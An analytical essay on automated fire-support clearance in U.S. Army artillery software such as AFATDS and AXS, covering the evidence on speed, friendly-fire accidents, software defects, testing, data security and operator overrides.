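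Operators seem to have judged that voice was quicker when it mattered, or at least more certain. Nemec and Caldwell blamed this on poor training and maintenance, and recommended weekly practice that started in the motor pool and moved out to realistic distances over six weeks. Part of the problem was that an armored observation vehicle could count as fully ready for action when its digital equipment was broken, because the readiness report covered only the chassis. Units testing their digital radios also sometimes forgot to switch off the local network, so the network carried the messages and the radios went untested. In *NTC's FDC Ways To Success*, another group of trainers, Holiday, Sahi and colleagues, found that the best battalions had strong fire direction centers, and saw the same weaknesses persist in other units for a year.

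Buckner, Cuff and colleagues, in *Reversing Negative Fire Support Trends at the National Training Center*, describe battalions that lose digital contact with the brigade as they move forward with their troops. The battalions all send their missions by voice or over a vehicle messaging system, and the brigade's staff has to type each one into AFATDS. With half a dozen missions in hand, the staff may then lose its link to the artillery battalion too. Missions that pile up like this take more than 30 minutes, and crews never complete some of them.

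Two brigades tried different remedies in 2024. The first, from the 1st Armored Division, sent radar detections straight to one designated battery and cut out most of the usual intervention points. It did this by voice because its digital links were unreliable, and still reported a huge improvement in response time. Some of the clearance work moved to the battery's leaders, who had to learn terms such as "air clearance" that most of them had never used.

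The second brigade, from the Third Infantry Division, gave its main fires headquarters commercial satellite links, including Starlink. Operators could send missions with a few clicks instead of reading them back over the radio. Buckner and colleagues report a record number of missions, faster execution and more accurate databases of control measures. Of these accounts, theirs comes closest to reporting both speed and correctness. But the article gives no times from before or after the change, no count of database errors and no comparison with a similar brigade using its old radios in the same exercise. It best supports the narrower point that AFATDS was much faster with a working connection than without one.

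### Claims since 2020

The best-known figure comes from Project Convergence, a series of U.S. Army experiments that began in Arizona in 2020. Army leaders said it had cut the time from sensor to shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. For a howitzer firing 20 kilometers, the 20 seconds can't include the shell's flight, which alone takes longer, or, on Cass's figures, the crew's work. If both numbers stop at the order to the gun, laying and flight add at least another 84 seconds to each. The full mission would then fall from about 21 minutes to 1 minute 44 seconds, which is still a large improvement, but twelvefold rather than sixtyfold.

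According to press accounts in 2022, GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program that matches reported targets with nearby guns, similarly cut the time from 20 minutes to about one. One minute is again too short for a crew to lay a gun and a shell to fly 20 kilometers. The figure may well be accurate for the step in which the program picks a battery, but a wartime army had little reason to publish how it cleared those missions or how often they went wrong.

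The XVIII Airborne Corps tested the Maven Smart System, software that gathers data from many sensors and helps staff find and assign targets. A Georgetown University research center reported in 2024 that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the output of one that had needed about 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. This comparison measures labor saved, not whether the smaller cell handled each target faster, which depends on how many targets it worked on at once.

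AXS has been widely praised, but few figures show how much time it saves. After a dry-fire mission with a rocket launcher in May 2025, the U.S. Army quoted a master sergeant from the office that represents AXS's future users, who called it "significantly faster than AFATDS". The mission had started in a separate targeting program, JTIC2S, and passed through AFATDS before reaching AXS, so any time recorded for the whole mission would have included time spent in the older software.

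The Army used the two programs side by side during Ivy Sting 1 at Fort Carson in September 2025. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* reports that a few days before the live firing, soldiers spent more than two hours troubleshooting AFATDS because of a fault in how it counted days. The same day, AXS was online before the crew had finished digging in the howitzer. Soldiers then destroyed one target with each program.

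The two hours are setup time, before any fire mission begins. They matter a great deal if the guns have to move often, and the officers at Fort Carson learned from Ukraine that a unit has seven to eight minutes before the enemy fires on it. But if a battery sets up once and then fires 120 missions, the two hours come to one minute per mission. The comparison is also based on one fault on one day. Officials told reporters that they were validating the system rather than stressing it, and the staff did not have several firing units to choose between.

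In Army Times, the division's commander cited the same episode as evidence that AXS could drastically shorten the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. Joe Welch of Army Futures Command, which was helping to develop the new system, called the difference from the old one "night and day", but neither he nor the commander said how long a mission took.

The closest thing to an experiment took place at Project Convergence in 2025, where an armored battalion fought an opposing force with NGC2 and then without it. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who led the Army's NGC2 team, told Defense News that the battalion had a decisive advantage with the new tools and rough parity without them. The battalion would probably have done better with the old tools if it had kept practicing on them. Kaloostian gave no mission times, and the advantage could have come from quicker fires,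 better knowledge of the enemy or steadier communications.

The 25th Infantry Division tried its own version in Hawaii in February 2026. Observers' handheld devices sent target data to a shared platform and to AXS at once, and a private 5G network carried missions to the howitzers. Writing for the Army office that runs the program, Bailey (2026) says in *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders’ readiness across the Pacific* that the division "accelerated its digital kill chain in just three months". The division and its contractors took those three months to build the new arrangement, and Bailey does not report how long a mission took before or after. Handheld devices and 5G would shorten the request and the last transfer to the gun. An Army general quoted in the article insists that commanders will still make the final judgments, so the time those judgments take would remain.

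| Source | Time | Parts covered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cass, 2021 | 10 seconds per transfer, 45 seconds at the howitzer | Transmission; the gun crew's work | Ideal planning figures |
| Cass, 2021 | 15 minutes | Call to first artillery rounds | One account of one mission |
| Buckner and colleagues, on 2024 | More than 30 minutes | Processing to completion, when links fail | Officers' general estimate |
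| Third Infantry Division, 2003 | A few minutes saved | Clearance, with one headquarters left out | The division's estimate |
| Third Infantry Division, 2003 | At least 5 minutes saved | Clearance and launcher preparation, side by side | The division's estimate |
| Breaking Defense, 2025 | More than 2 hours with AFATDS; ready before the gun was dug in with AXS | Setting up | One trial of each |
| Army leaders, on 2020 | 20 minutes cut to 20 seconds | Sensor to shooter, without the flight | Official claim |
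| Press accounts of GIS Arta, 2022 | 20 minutes cut to about 1 | Probably target report to order | Wartime claim |

None of these is an independent measurement. The training-center accounts and the Iraq report deserve more trust than the recent claims, because the people who wrote them were describing their own side's failures and had no program to defend.

### Whether clearance itself became faster

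Automation has almost certainly shortened some steps of clearance. AFATDS checks a mission against hundreds of stored areas faster than an officer can with a paper map, and it addresses the coordination request to the area's owner without anyone having to look up who that is. When no flag or rule delays a mission, clearance that once took a radio call now takes a few seconds, assuming that a staff would have made the call.

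When a mission is flagged, the owner of the measure still has to notice the request, find out where the patrol is and answer. No published evidence shows that this has become quicker since AFATDS entered service in 1996. The only time savings attributed to clearance and given in minutes are the Third Infantry Division's two estimates from Iraq.

AXS may not handle clearance in the larger headquarters. A warrant officer at the 2025 rocket test said that JTIC2S was in a position to run all coordination and deconfliction for corps and divisions. If the Army divides the work that way, comparing AXS with AFATDS leaves out most of the clearance above the brigade. The Army's claim that RAMS saves time is more relevant, because finding a safe path through busy airspace is clearance.

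Claims that automation saves time are hard to interpret without a count of mistakes. In their 1996 article, Odierno and Swingle warned of the temptation to clear fires just by looking at the AFATDS map. The map showed only the data the system had, and it was less current for units without AFATDS. They insisted that staffs still check with the maneuver commanders, down to the lowest level. Skipping that check would save several minutes on every mission, which a timing study would record as faster clearance.

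We know of no published comparison that recorded both times and mistakes as similar staffs processed the same missions with and without automated clearance. Such a trial would not need live ammunition. Two brigade staffs could each work through 200 scripted missions, half with AFATDS and half with voice and charts, and then swap halves. The script could include 20 missions that violate a no-fire area and another 20 in which the no-fire area is out of date. Observers would time each part separately, publish the slowest tenth as well as the median, and count how many of those missions reached the guns.

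## Errors that a passed check does not reveal

A mission that passes the automated check can still kill friendly troops or civilians. Somebody may have entered wrong data or none, or the coordination measure that should have stopped the mission may never have reached the database. The software may also have a defect, or it may not test for a particular danger, such as a shell landing far from its aim point.

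| Error | Example at the road junction | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing input | The observer sends his own coordinates instead of the junction's | Bombing near Kandahar, 2001 (an air attack, with no reported role for AFATDS) |
| Measure absent from the database | The neighbor never entered the no-fire area around the patrol | None found |
| Danger the check does not test | The crew loads too much propellant and the shell overshoots | Artillery accident in Oklahoma, 1989 |
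| Defect in the software | The program miscalculates the distance to the no-fire area | None found for AFATDS or AXS; Patriot air defense system, 1991 |

The table omits the accident people most often connect with AFATDS, which happened at Fort Drum, New York, in 2002. Its cause is not public, and the accident could belong in more than one row depending on the cause.

### Wrong coordinates that look right

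On December 5, 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on American special forces and their Afghan allies north of Kandahar, killing three Americans and five Afghans. A day later, CNN (2001) broadcast Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's list of possible causes. The coordinates could have been wrong from the start, or someone could have sent them, received them or entered them in the fire control system incorrectly. The weapon might also have had a bent pin.

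The first four items on Rumsfeld's list are steps that people perform. If each goes right 99.9 percent of the time, all four go right 99.6 percent of the time, so about one mission in 250 has wrong coordinates. At 120 missions an hour, the figure in the AFATDS design specification, that is about one every two hours. Digital systems improve on this because a message that nobody retypes leaves mainly the first step, which cuts the rate to one in 1,000. But a mistake at that first step then reaches every headquarters in the same form, so nobody along the way has a second version to compare it with.

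The mistake at Kandahar seems to have come from a GPS receiver. Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, reported a senior defense official's account in the Washington Post. An Air Force controller on the ground had used the receiver to calculate the position of a Taliban outpost for a Navy jet, in degrees, minutes and seconds. The B-52's crew needed the same position in decimal degrees, so he calculated it again and recorded the result. Then the battery died. He replaced it without realizing that the receiver would display its own location when it restarted, and he read those coordinates to the bomber.

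The published evidence for this is thin because it comes from one official, whom the Post did not name. U.S. Central Command declined to comment because its investigation was not finished. More than a decade later, Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire* repeated the story as established fact, but had the restarted device itself transmit the aim point to the bomber. The Post's version of this detail is more likely, because CNN reported the day after the bombing that someone on the ground had radioed the coordinates. Accounts also differ on where the bomb fell. The *Defense Department Report, December 5* put the explosion about 100 meters from the troops, while Loeb's official said the bomb landed on their command post.

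If the official was right, the weapon worked as designed. The coordinates were complete, in the right format and in the right part of Afghanistan, so a program that tested only whether they were valid would have accepted them. But if someone had drawn a no-fire area around the command post, the aim point would have been inside it, and AFATDS would have flagged the mission with any buffer. Without such an area, the version of AFATDS in use at the time would not have flagged it, because it did not test missions against friendly unit symbols.

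Checking a target against even a complete set of no-fire areas catches wrong coordinates only if they happen to fall inside one. If the receiver had displayed the coordinates of a village that nobody had marked, the mission would have passed the check.

In *Combat fire support*, a self-published analysis of the accident, Harel blames the equipment's design more than the controller. He argues that the receiver should not have been able to switch from the target's position to its own during an attack, or should at least have raised an alarm. He also wants the supporting unit to tell the troops on the ground where it intends to strike, so that they can object. According to Harel, this second remedy was added to safety guidelines in 1993, after an accident at Tze'elim in Israel.

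Whether a readback catches an error depends on how the crew describes the point. If the bomber crew had read back the coordinates, they would have matched the display in the controller's hand, but he would have stopped the crew if they had said "we are about to bomb a point zero meters from you". Software that has the observer's location can easily check its distance from the target on every mission.

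Small coordinate errors are harder to notice than large ones. Neumann (2002), in *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems*, lists a bomb that went astray because someone mistyped one digit of a coordinate. In a ten-digit military grid reference, five digits give the distance east and five the distance north. A wrong first digit in either group moves the point by at least 10 kilometers, which an operator may well spot on the map. A wrong third digit moves it by only 100 to 900 meters, so the target still looks plausible but may be on the friendly side of a river.

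Coordinate formats and reference systems can also introduce errors. A latitude of 31 degrees, 30 minutes and 30 seconds is 31.5083 in decimal degrees. Running the digits together as 31.3030 puts the target almost 23 kilometers too far south. Maps also use different datums, the reference frames that tie coordinates to the ground. Around Tokyo, the same coordinates mark points about 450 meters apart in the old Japanese datum and the one GPS uses. If a staff stores no-fire areas in one datum and receives targets in the other, the check can pass a mission it should have flagged.

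### Control measures that nobody entered

We know of no published accident report that traces deaths to a no-fire area missing from AFATDS. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because armies release few of their investigations, and an investigating board might well record such an accident as a failure to coordinate without saying what the database contained. The nearest published examples are less direct. In 2001, the 4th Infantry Division's database still had no-fire areas around towns whose inhabitants had left, which was a harmless error. In Iraq in 2003, the Third Infantry Division's maps showed all the lines, but two of them crossed.

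The same kind of mistake can occur without a database. In June 2014, five American soldiers died in a bombing in Zabul province, Afghanistan. The military's investigation found that the crew of a B-1 bomber had looked for friendly troops by searching for their infrared strobe lights, which the aircraft's targeting pod could not detect. Neither the crew nor the controller on the ground knew this, so they took the absence of strobes as a sign that the men they saw were enemies.

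AFATDS has the same limitation when it searches its stored measures and finds none near the target. The operator sees the same result whether the patrol is somewhere else or is near the target with no stored area around it.

Suppose a brigade has 40 patrols and outposts that need no-fire areas, and at any moment its staff has 95 percent of those areas entered correctly, which leaves two units unprotected. Checking more missions will not find those two, however fast or exact the comparison. To find them, the staff has to start from its list of units and check which have no area. Software could do this too, by listing every unit that reports a position but has no current no-fire area around it. Neither Boatner nor Odierno and Swingle mention such a test in their descriptions of AFATDS, and it does not appear in public accounts of AXS.

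### Shells that miss the aim point

American gunnery doctrine lists five things a battery needs to hit a target without adjusting its fire: the location of the target, the location of the guns, information about the weapon and ammunition, the weather, and a correct computation. The check against areas on the ground uses only the target's location. If one of the other four is wrong, the shell lands somewhere the check did not cover.

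Weather can push a shell far off target. StrategyPage (2003) reported that American artillery crews in Afghanistan found the air even thinner than they expected at that altitude. The platoon that would normally have measured it was still in the United States. Shells fired at targets about 10 kilometers away missed by several hundred meters until the artillery connected to the Air Force's weather data. StrategyPage is not a strong source for the size of the error, but an article by First Lieutenant Joshua Mitchell in Field Artillery (2003) describes the same remedy, using Air Force weather support to fire accurately in Afghanistan.

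With an error of that size, the standard 300-meter buffer is not a safe margin. The software draws it around the aim point, so if a shell lands 400 meters away, fragments can reach ground well outside the buffer.

Muzzle velocity, the speed at which a shell leaves the barrel, causes a similar error. It falls as a barrel wears, and it varies with the batch of propellant and the propellant's temperature. Without air resistance, a shell's range is

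R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is the muzzle velocity, θ the barrel's elevation and g the acceleration of gravity. Since range grows with the square of v, a shell that is 1 percent slow falls about 2 percent short. A gun firing 20 kilometers at 45 degrees needs a muzzle velocity of about 443 meters a second in this simplified case. If wear has reduced that by 5 meters a second and nobody has updated the figure, the shell lands about 450 meters short. Air resistance makes the real error smaller, but it remains large enough to matter.

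Crews can measure muzzle velocity with a small radar on the gun and enter the result, and the fire direction computer then corrects the firing data, for example by raising the barrel slightly. If they enter an old value, or one from a different gun, the computer produces precise firing data that is wrong for the gun being fired. The boundary check still gives the same result, because the target and the control measures haven't changed.

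The effect on safety depends on whether the error is random or the same every time. Suppose the edge of a no-fire area runs across the line of fire, 300 meters short of the target. If shells scatter around the target with a standard deviation of 150 meters in range, about 2.3 percent land inside the area. If an uncorrected error in muzzle velocity also moves the whole pattern 200 meters toward the guns, the share rises to about 25 percent, yet the mission still passes a check with a buffer of less than 300 meters.

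The crew can also set correct firing data wrongly on the gun. Gunners measure angles in mils, with 6,400 mils in a circle. At a range of 20 kilometers, an error of one mil in direction moves the shell about 20 meters sideways. A gunner who sets the hundreds digit off by one makes an error of 100 mils, or almost 2 kilometers at that range.

A howitzer shell killed three soldiers in Oklahoma in September 1989. According to Deseret News' *Errant shell kills 3 soldiers, hurts 23 in Oklahoma*, it overshot its target by half a mile and landed 10 to 15 feet behind soldiers who had lined up to leave a rifle range. A New York Times report from that December, which a forum user called ArtyEngineer (2008) copied out, attributed the accident to a crew that had not removed the excess bags of propellant powder before firing. The base commander decided not to court-martial the two gunners whom investigators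 had charged.

ArtyEngineer posted the report almost twenty years later, in a discussion of how crews could still fire outside the permitted area when data went digitally from the observer to the guns. The digital link can send the right charge to the gun's display, but a soldier still has to take the right number of bags out of the canister. Sensors on the gun could check some of this work, but a check at headquarters can't, because it finishes before the work begins.

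### Fort Drum, March 20, 2002

Two 105 mm high-explosive howitzer shells exploded near a mess tent at Fort Drum while soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division's 110th Military Intelligence Battalion were eating breakfast. Associated Press (2002) reported that Private First Class William Hamm was killed and 14 others were injured. One of the injured, Staff Sergeant Eric Hall, died that night, leaving two dead and 13 wounded.

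The crew was taking part in one of the post's two annual live-fire exercises. It had fired from about three miles away, and an Army spokesman said the shells would have made no sound as they approached. The soldiers were about 200 yards from the edge of a 90-square-mile target area. According to AccessWDUN's *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent*, the point of impact was about a mile and a half short of the target.

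A mile and a half is about 2,400 meters. If the staff had drawn a no-fire area with a radius of 200 meters around the tent, its edge would have been about 2,200 meters from the aim point. A check with a buffer of 300 meters, 600 meters, or the 2,000 meters that the 4th Infantry Division used for rockets would have passed the mission. This assumes that the target in the computer was the one the crew intended.

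The Army sent a team from Fort Rucker, Alabama, to investigate, according to a second Associated Press report, *Army Training Accident Kills Soldier*. A Defense Department spokeswoman expected the team's report in six to nine months. The findings do not appear to be public, and the press reports from that week don't give a cause or mention AFATDS.

A story nevertheless circulates that AFATDS caused the accident because nobody entered the target's altitude and the software treated the blank as zero, or sea level. We found no support for this in Army findings or established press reports. We can use the distances to test roughly whether it could be true.

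The error would at least have been in the right direction, making the shells fall short. Fort Drum's airfield is about 210 meters above sea level. If the guns and the target were both at about 200 meters and the computer put the target at zero, it would have aimed at a point 200 meters underground. A shell would have hit the surface before reaching the horizontal position of that point.

The size of the error is harder to explain. A shell that comes down at 15 degrees and hits ground 200 meters higher than expected lands about 750 meters short, less than a third of the reported mile and a half. To land three miles from the gun and a mile and a half short of the target, the shells would have had to leave the barrel at about 650 meters a second, with the barrel raised only about 3 degrees. That calculation ignores air resistance, which makes real shells come down more steeply and reduces the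 shortfall further. The press may have rounded the distances, but the reported account requires an unusually flat shot.

A wrong charge fits more easily. At the same elevation, and again ignoring air resistance, a shell that travels three miles instead of four and a half would have left the barrel about 18 percent too slowly. Neighboring charges at the upper end of a 105 mm howitzer's scale differ in muzzle velocity by roughly that much. This is not evidence that the crew used the wrong charge, because a wrong elevation or a wrong target location could have produced the same distance. But an ordinary mistake at the gun explains the numbers at least as well as the story about the software does.

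Both shells fell short near the same tent, which suggests a shared cause, such as the firing data or the charge, and makes a single faulty round less likely.

Whatever happened at Fort Drum, software should not treat a blank field as a zero. Zero is a valid altitude on a beach, so no later step can detect that nobody entered it, even in the hills of northern New York, where it is wrong. A program can require an altitude before it computes, or take one from stored terrain data and show its source. The receiver at Kandahar, as Loeb's official described it, had the same weakness, because it displayed a valid position that the user had not asked for.

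### Defects in the program

We know of no public account that blames a defect in AFATDS or AXS for fire that hit the wrong place, but other military software has failed with deadly results. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. One of his examples is the Patriot air defense system, which failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War. The missile struck a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers.

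The General Accounting Office, which audits programs for Congress, explained the defect in 1992. Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, and the computer kept only the first 24. This made each tick too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous operation, the computer had counted 3.6 million ticks, and the error had grown to

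3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time, so the software miscalculated where the missile would appear next, searched the wrong part of the sky and found nothing.

Testers could easily have missed this defect, because the error after one hour was only about 0.003 seconds. The Army had not expected crews to run a battery for days without restarting it. Israeli users had warned about the loss of accuracy two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, and corrected software arrived there the day after it.

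The operators at Dhahran received no alarm, and a defect in a clearance program could also give no warning. If an update broke the comparison with one type of restricted area, missions near those areas would pass the check. The staff would see fewer flags than usual, which they might welcome on a busy day.

A day-counting fault delayed AFATDS at Fort Carson in 2025, but everyone knew something was wrong. A similar fault could do more harm if the program kept running with the wrong date. A no-fire area set for Thursday would then be inactive on Thursday but still appear in its usual place on the operator's map.

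Units can look for failures that produce no warning by entering test missions that the software should flag. The Army's required pre-operation rehearsals would be a good time to do this. For each type of restrictive measure, a staff could place one aim point inside the measure, another just outside its buffer, and a third inside a measure that has expired. If the program flags the first and passes the other two, that part of the check works with the current settings. The test takes a few minutes and doesn't require access to the source code.

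### What nobody counted

Without an accident rate from before AFATDS, nobody can say whether automated checks reduced accidents. *Who Goes There*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment after the Gulf War, gives the best-known figures from that period. Friendly fire caused 24 percent of American combat deaths in that war. In the few earlier conflicts with good data, it accounted for at least 10 percent of losses.

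These figures cover tanks, aircraft and rifles as well as artillery, so AFATDS would have checked only some of the attacks behind them. The percentages also depend on how many soldiers the enemy kills. An army that loses 35 soldiers to its own fire and 111 to the enemy has a friendly-fire share of 24 percent. If the enemy had killed 315 instead, the share would have been 10 percent, with the same number of friendly-fire deaths. A useful baseline for clearance would be the share of all missions fired that endangered friendly troops.

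Training accidents are easier to count than combat accidents, but for years the Marine Corps did not compile its cases. Jeff Gibbs, who took charge of supporting its M198 howitzer in October 2001, told Marine Corps Systems Command (2002) that there had been no central method for examining artillery accidents. A unit would fix a problem locally, and the rest of the Corps never applied the solution. Gibbs's team was introducing a common method for reviewing accidents when two accidents of different types occurred within eight days in February 2002.

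Combat counts can also miss cases. In March 2002, the Associated Press reported that Chief Warrant Officer Stanley Harriman, whom the Army had believed killed by an enemy mortar in Afghanistan, might have died from American fire (Jelinek, 2002). The Pentagon corrected the record within a month, but only because someone reexamined the case. Near misses leave even less evidence. If a wrong muzzle velocity causes a shell to land in an empty field, the observer corrects the aim and the mission continues.

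So the small number of published accidents involving AFATDS could mean that the system is very safe, or that its errors mostly send rounds where there are no people.

### How developers and soldiers test a release

The makers of AFATDS tested it extensively. *The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System Proves Successful in Battle* (Palmer, 2004) describes how Raytheon built the program as a series of releases, each with more functions than the last. For every release, the company analyzed the requirements, designed and wrote the code, and tested the parts separately and then together. AFATDS was certified for safety and security and met the Defense Department's standard for software that shares a common computing environment. Palmer was writing about an award-winning project in a defense software journal, and she did not list the defects that the tests found.

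AFATDS exchanged data with more than 50 other digital systems, and its hardware kept changing. Each connection can turn a correct message into a wrong one. If one program sends the radius of a no-fire area in meters and another reads the number as yards, the radius shrinks by about 9 percent and the protected area by about 16 percent, even though both programs work as their developers intended.

Testers look for this sort of error during interoperability certification by sending messages between systems and confirming that each receiver stores what the sender meant. They have to repeat the work when either system changes. If each of the 50 partner systems issued one update a year, testers would have to recheck almost one AFATDS connection a week, even if AFATDS's own code stayed the same. Because these tests only check that information such as a no-fire area arrives intact, they can't detect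 that a battalion drew the area around the wrong village.

In operational tests, soldiers use the software themselves. Mobility Engineering's *Artillery Soldiers Test Updates to Advanced High-Tech Targeting Systems* described a test in which a team led by an Army major and a captain ran AFATDS at several locations. The testers pushed the software to its limits so that the product manager and the soldiers could trust it under a heavy workload. Howitzers and rocket launchers can exchange data with AFATDS, so such a test can cover the whole chain to the weapon.

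Testing the program under a heavy workload shows whether it slows down, loses messages or crashes. To find out whether it clears dangerous missions, testers need to know beforehand whether each mission should be cleared. If the program clears all 1,000 missions in a test but should have stopped 50 of them, it has made 50 errors.

If a program handles n independent test missions without a mistake, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/n. After 3,000 error-free missions, that limit is 0.1 percent, so a brigade that processes 120 missions an hour could still see about one error every eight hours. The calculation also assumes that the test missions resemble the real ones. The Patriot tests may have produced no errors because none of them had to run for 100 hours.

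The Army's Armaments Center, which leads the development of AXS, wants both very high reliability and much more frequent releases. Arnold and colleagues describe a "zero-defect culture" in the center's work on software that controls weapons. Their evidence is mostly about the organization. The center has spent nearly two decades at the highest level of Capability Maturity Model Integration, a scale for rating how well organizations manage their development process, and in January 2026 it received its second Navy-named award for software maintenance. Palmer cited an earlier version of the same scale for Raytheon. A good process should lead to fewer defects, but Arnold and colleagues do not say how many defects users found in AXS or how serious they were.

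Frequent releases can help with safety. A team that makes small changes every three months has less new code to search if something breaks, and soldiers don't wait years for a correction. The center's "software factory" builds each version automatically, scans it early for security weaknesses and runs automated tests. A computer can repeat thousands of boundary checks overnight, which no team of soldiers could do every quarter.

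Such tests cannot detect an error that is also in their stored answers. A developer might misunderstand a rule, write code that lets artillery fire short of a coordinated fire line without coordination, and then write a test that expects the mission to pass. The test passes in every release, and the automatic report shows no defects. Someone who knows the doctrine has to write or review the expected answers, and do so again when the doctrine changes.

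An outside agency used to run the Army's interoperability certification for its mortar software, which cost more and complicated the schedule. The center's mortar team has since written a procedure that builds this testing into its own planned events, with integrated test teams. Arnold and colleagues say this reduced risks, costs and delays. It probably finds mismatches sooner, but an outside tester has no deadline to protect and doesn't share the developers' assumptions. The article does not explain how much of that independence remains. It describes the change only for mortars and does not say that AXS certifies itself in the same way.

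### Security of the shared data

All of these tests are reliable only if unauthorized users cannot change the stored measures. In September 2025, an internal Army memo rated an early prototype of NGC2 "very high risk". Reuters and Breaking Defense reported the memo that October. According to the memo, the Army could not control which users saw which data, track what those users did, or confirm that the software was secure. Some third-party applications had not gone through the Army's own security review.

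The Army's chief information officer replied that the assessment was part of a process for finding and reducing such weaknesses. Anduril, which leads the team building the prototype, called the memo an outdated snapshot. Palantir, also on the team, denied that the review had found any vulnerability in its own platform. A prototype that is a few months old will often fail a security review, and an early review is supposed to find problems before soldiers depend on the system. Still, all three replies came from organizations responsible for the program, and none included a new assessment that outsiders could compare with the first.

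For clearance, an enemy who can write to the database is at least as dangerous as one who can read its secrets, although press coverage concentrated on the latter. An intruder can delete a no-fire area, move it by a kilometer or change its end time without touching the software that checks missions. The check then runs correctly on the altered data and passes a mission it should have stopped. With AFATDS, an intruder who changes one headquarters' database may leave the old version at the others, where somebody can notice the difference. In NGC2, staffs read the same record, so they would all see the same false data.

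The Army can limit this risk by letting only a measure's owner change it and by notifying the owner of every change. It also needs a log of who changed what and when, so the memo's warning about following users' actions matters for safety as well as secrecy. If shells landed on a patrol and investigators found its no-fire area two kilometers away, they could not tell without the log whether a clerk had mistyped a digit, an update had corrupted the record, or an intruder had moved the area.

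## Operator overrides and routine approval

Even with sound software and accurate data, the outcome depends on the operators, who can ignore a flag or approve whatever appears on their screens. People often use "override" for everything an operator does at this point, so the word covers four different acts, only two of which go against the software.

| Act | At the road junction | Override? |
|---|---|---|
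| The owner of the measure approves a request | The neighboring battalion replies that its patrol has left | No |
| An operator fires despite a flag | The fire support element sends the mission on while the neighbor is still checking | Yes |
| An operator stops a mission that passed | Nobody entered an area for the patrol, but a sergeant remembers it and holds the mission | Yes |
| An operator accepts a recommendation without examining it | AFATDS recommends cannon, and the operator accepts without looking at the map | No |

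The owner's approval adds information the software lacked, such as news that the patrol has left. An operator who fires despite a flag replaces the owner's judgment with his own. Of the four acts, only stopping a mission that passed the software's check can save a patrol nobody entered in the system.

Routine approval is hard to detect because it leaves the same record as careful approval. A tired officer at the neighboring battalion, for example, may approve every request that arrives. In the Air Land Sea Application Center's 1995 scenario, a careless "OK" at the corps did limited harm, but a careless "approve" from the liaison team would have sent the mission to the launcher.

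### What a log would have to show

We know of no published figure for how often operators override AFATDS or JADOCS, or how often owners deny requests. The armed forces may keep such figures, and a longer search of military archives might find some.

A bare rate would not settle much anyway. Suppose a brigade's log shows that owners approved 970 of 1,000 flagged missions. They may have approved out of habit. They may also have been right nearly every time, because the areas no longer had anyone to protect. To tell the difference, an investigator would need four things for each mission:

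- the result of the check, with the control measure, its version and the buffer distance
- who acted on the mission and when, how long the prompt had been open, and whether the operator had looked at the map
- the owner's answer, and the reason for any override
- where the rounds landed and who was there

The last item is hard to collect because nobody investigates a mission that seems to have gone well. Logs also can't record what an operator was thinking. Trainers could measure routine approval by secretly adding bad missions to an exercise. If the staff approved 10 of 50 missions that any careful operator would refuse, the true rate would probably lie between 10 and 34 percent.

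### Thirty-four rounds into a no-fire zone

The clearest override we know of predates both programs. The U.S. Army's *Special Operational Report* (1968), on casualties from the Army's own fire, describes this Vietnam-era case without naming the place or the units.

A fire direction center computed charge 4, but the procedure for reading commands back broke down and the battery fired charge 7, which is much stronger. The shells landed in an American base camp, killing one soldier and wounding 37. The camp's commander took them for an enemy attack and ordered an alert. The fire support staff of the division, which the Army calls "X" Division, began firing at previously cleared targets from which enemy mortars might be shooting.

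Meanwhile, a mortar unit in the adjacent division's area was firing at targets of its own, from a position that "X" Division didn't know about. A radar operator detected its shells and reported them as incoming, although they were landing outside the camp. An observer in a tower saw flashes in the same direction. "X" Division asked the adjacent division for permission to fire on the suspected mortars and was refused. "X" Division's staff replied that it would authorize the fire anyway if the mortars kept shooting. When the radar operator reported more rounds, the staff told its batteries to aim at the mortars. The batteries objected that the target was in a no-fire zone.

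Two minutes later, the division's artillery commander decided to fire. The 34 rounds killed 12 people and wounded 40 in and around a friendly installation. The firing stopped because an American gunship had arrived overhead. The episode lasted 23 minutes.

The commander had received two correct warnings, one from the owner of the ground and one from his own batteries. The radar operator and the observer in the tower had both detected the friendly mortars, and the 38 casualties came from an American battery. But nothing the commander had been told established whose mortars they were, and the two reports and the casualties together looked like good evidence of an enemy attack.

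He may not have thought he was breaking a rule. Under his division's operations plan, the staff were to engage such targets "without waiting clearance" once a mortar or rocket attack had begun. The adjacent division's rules were inconsistent with this, and that division had not reported the locations of all its firing units.

### What a software lock would have changed

If software had controlled those guns and blocked every mission aimed into a no-fire zone until the zone's owner approved it, it would have stopped all 34 rounds, because the adjacent division had already refused. A check against reported friendly positions would have missed the danger, because nobody had reported the mortar unit to "X" Division. The no-fire zone covered the target whether or not the unit had been reported.

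The lock's effect depends on who can open it. If the artillery commander could, the lock would probably have changed little, since he had just dismissed the same objection from his own batteries. If the staff had set up the software to follow the operations plan, the lock would have stayed open for as long as the attack lasted. Crews can also fire on a voice command, whatever the computer shows. No lock of this kind would have prevented the first accident, in which the battery fired the wrong charge.

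Today's doctrine similarly allows units to fire into no-fire areas in self-defense, and the artillery commander believed he was in exactly this situation. Software that allowed this exception would have let him fire, but without it, troops under a real attack would have to wait for a neighboring unit to answer.

Whether that wait is worthwhile depends on how often the no-fire area still protects someone. Let p be the chance that the target is friendly, H the casualties from firing on friendly troops, and C the casualties from leaving a real enemy alone. A lock that nobody can open does less harm than firing when

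pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H)

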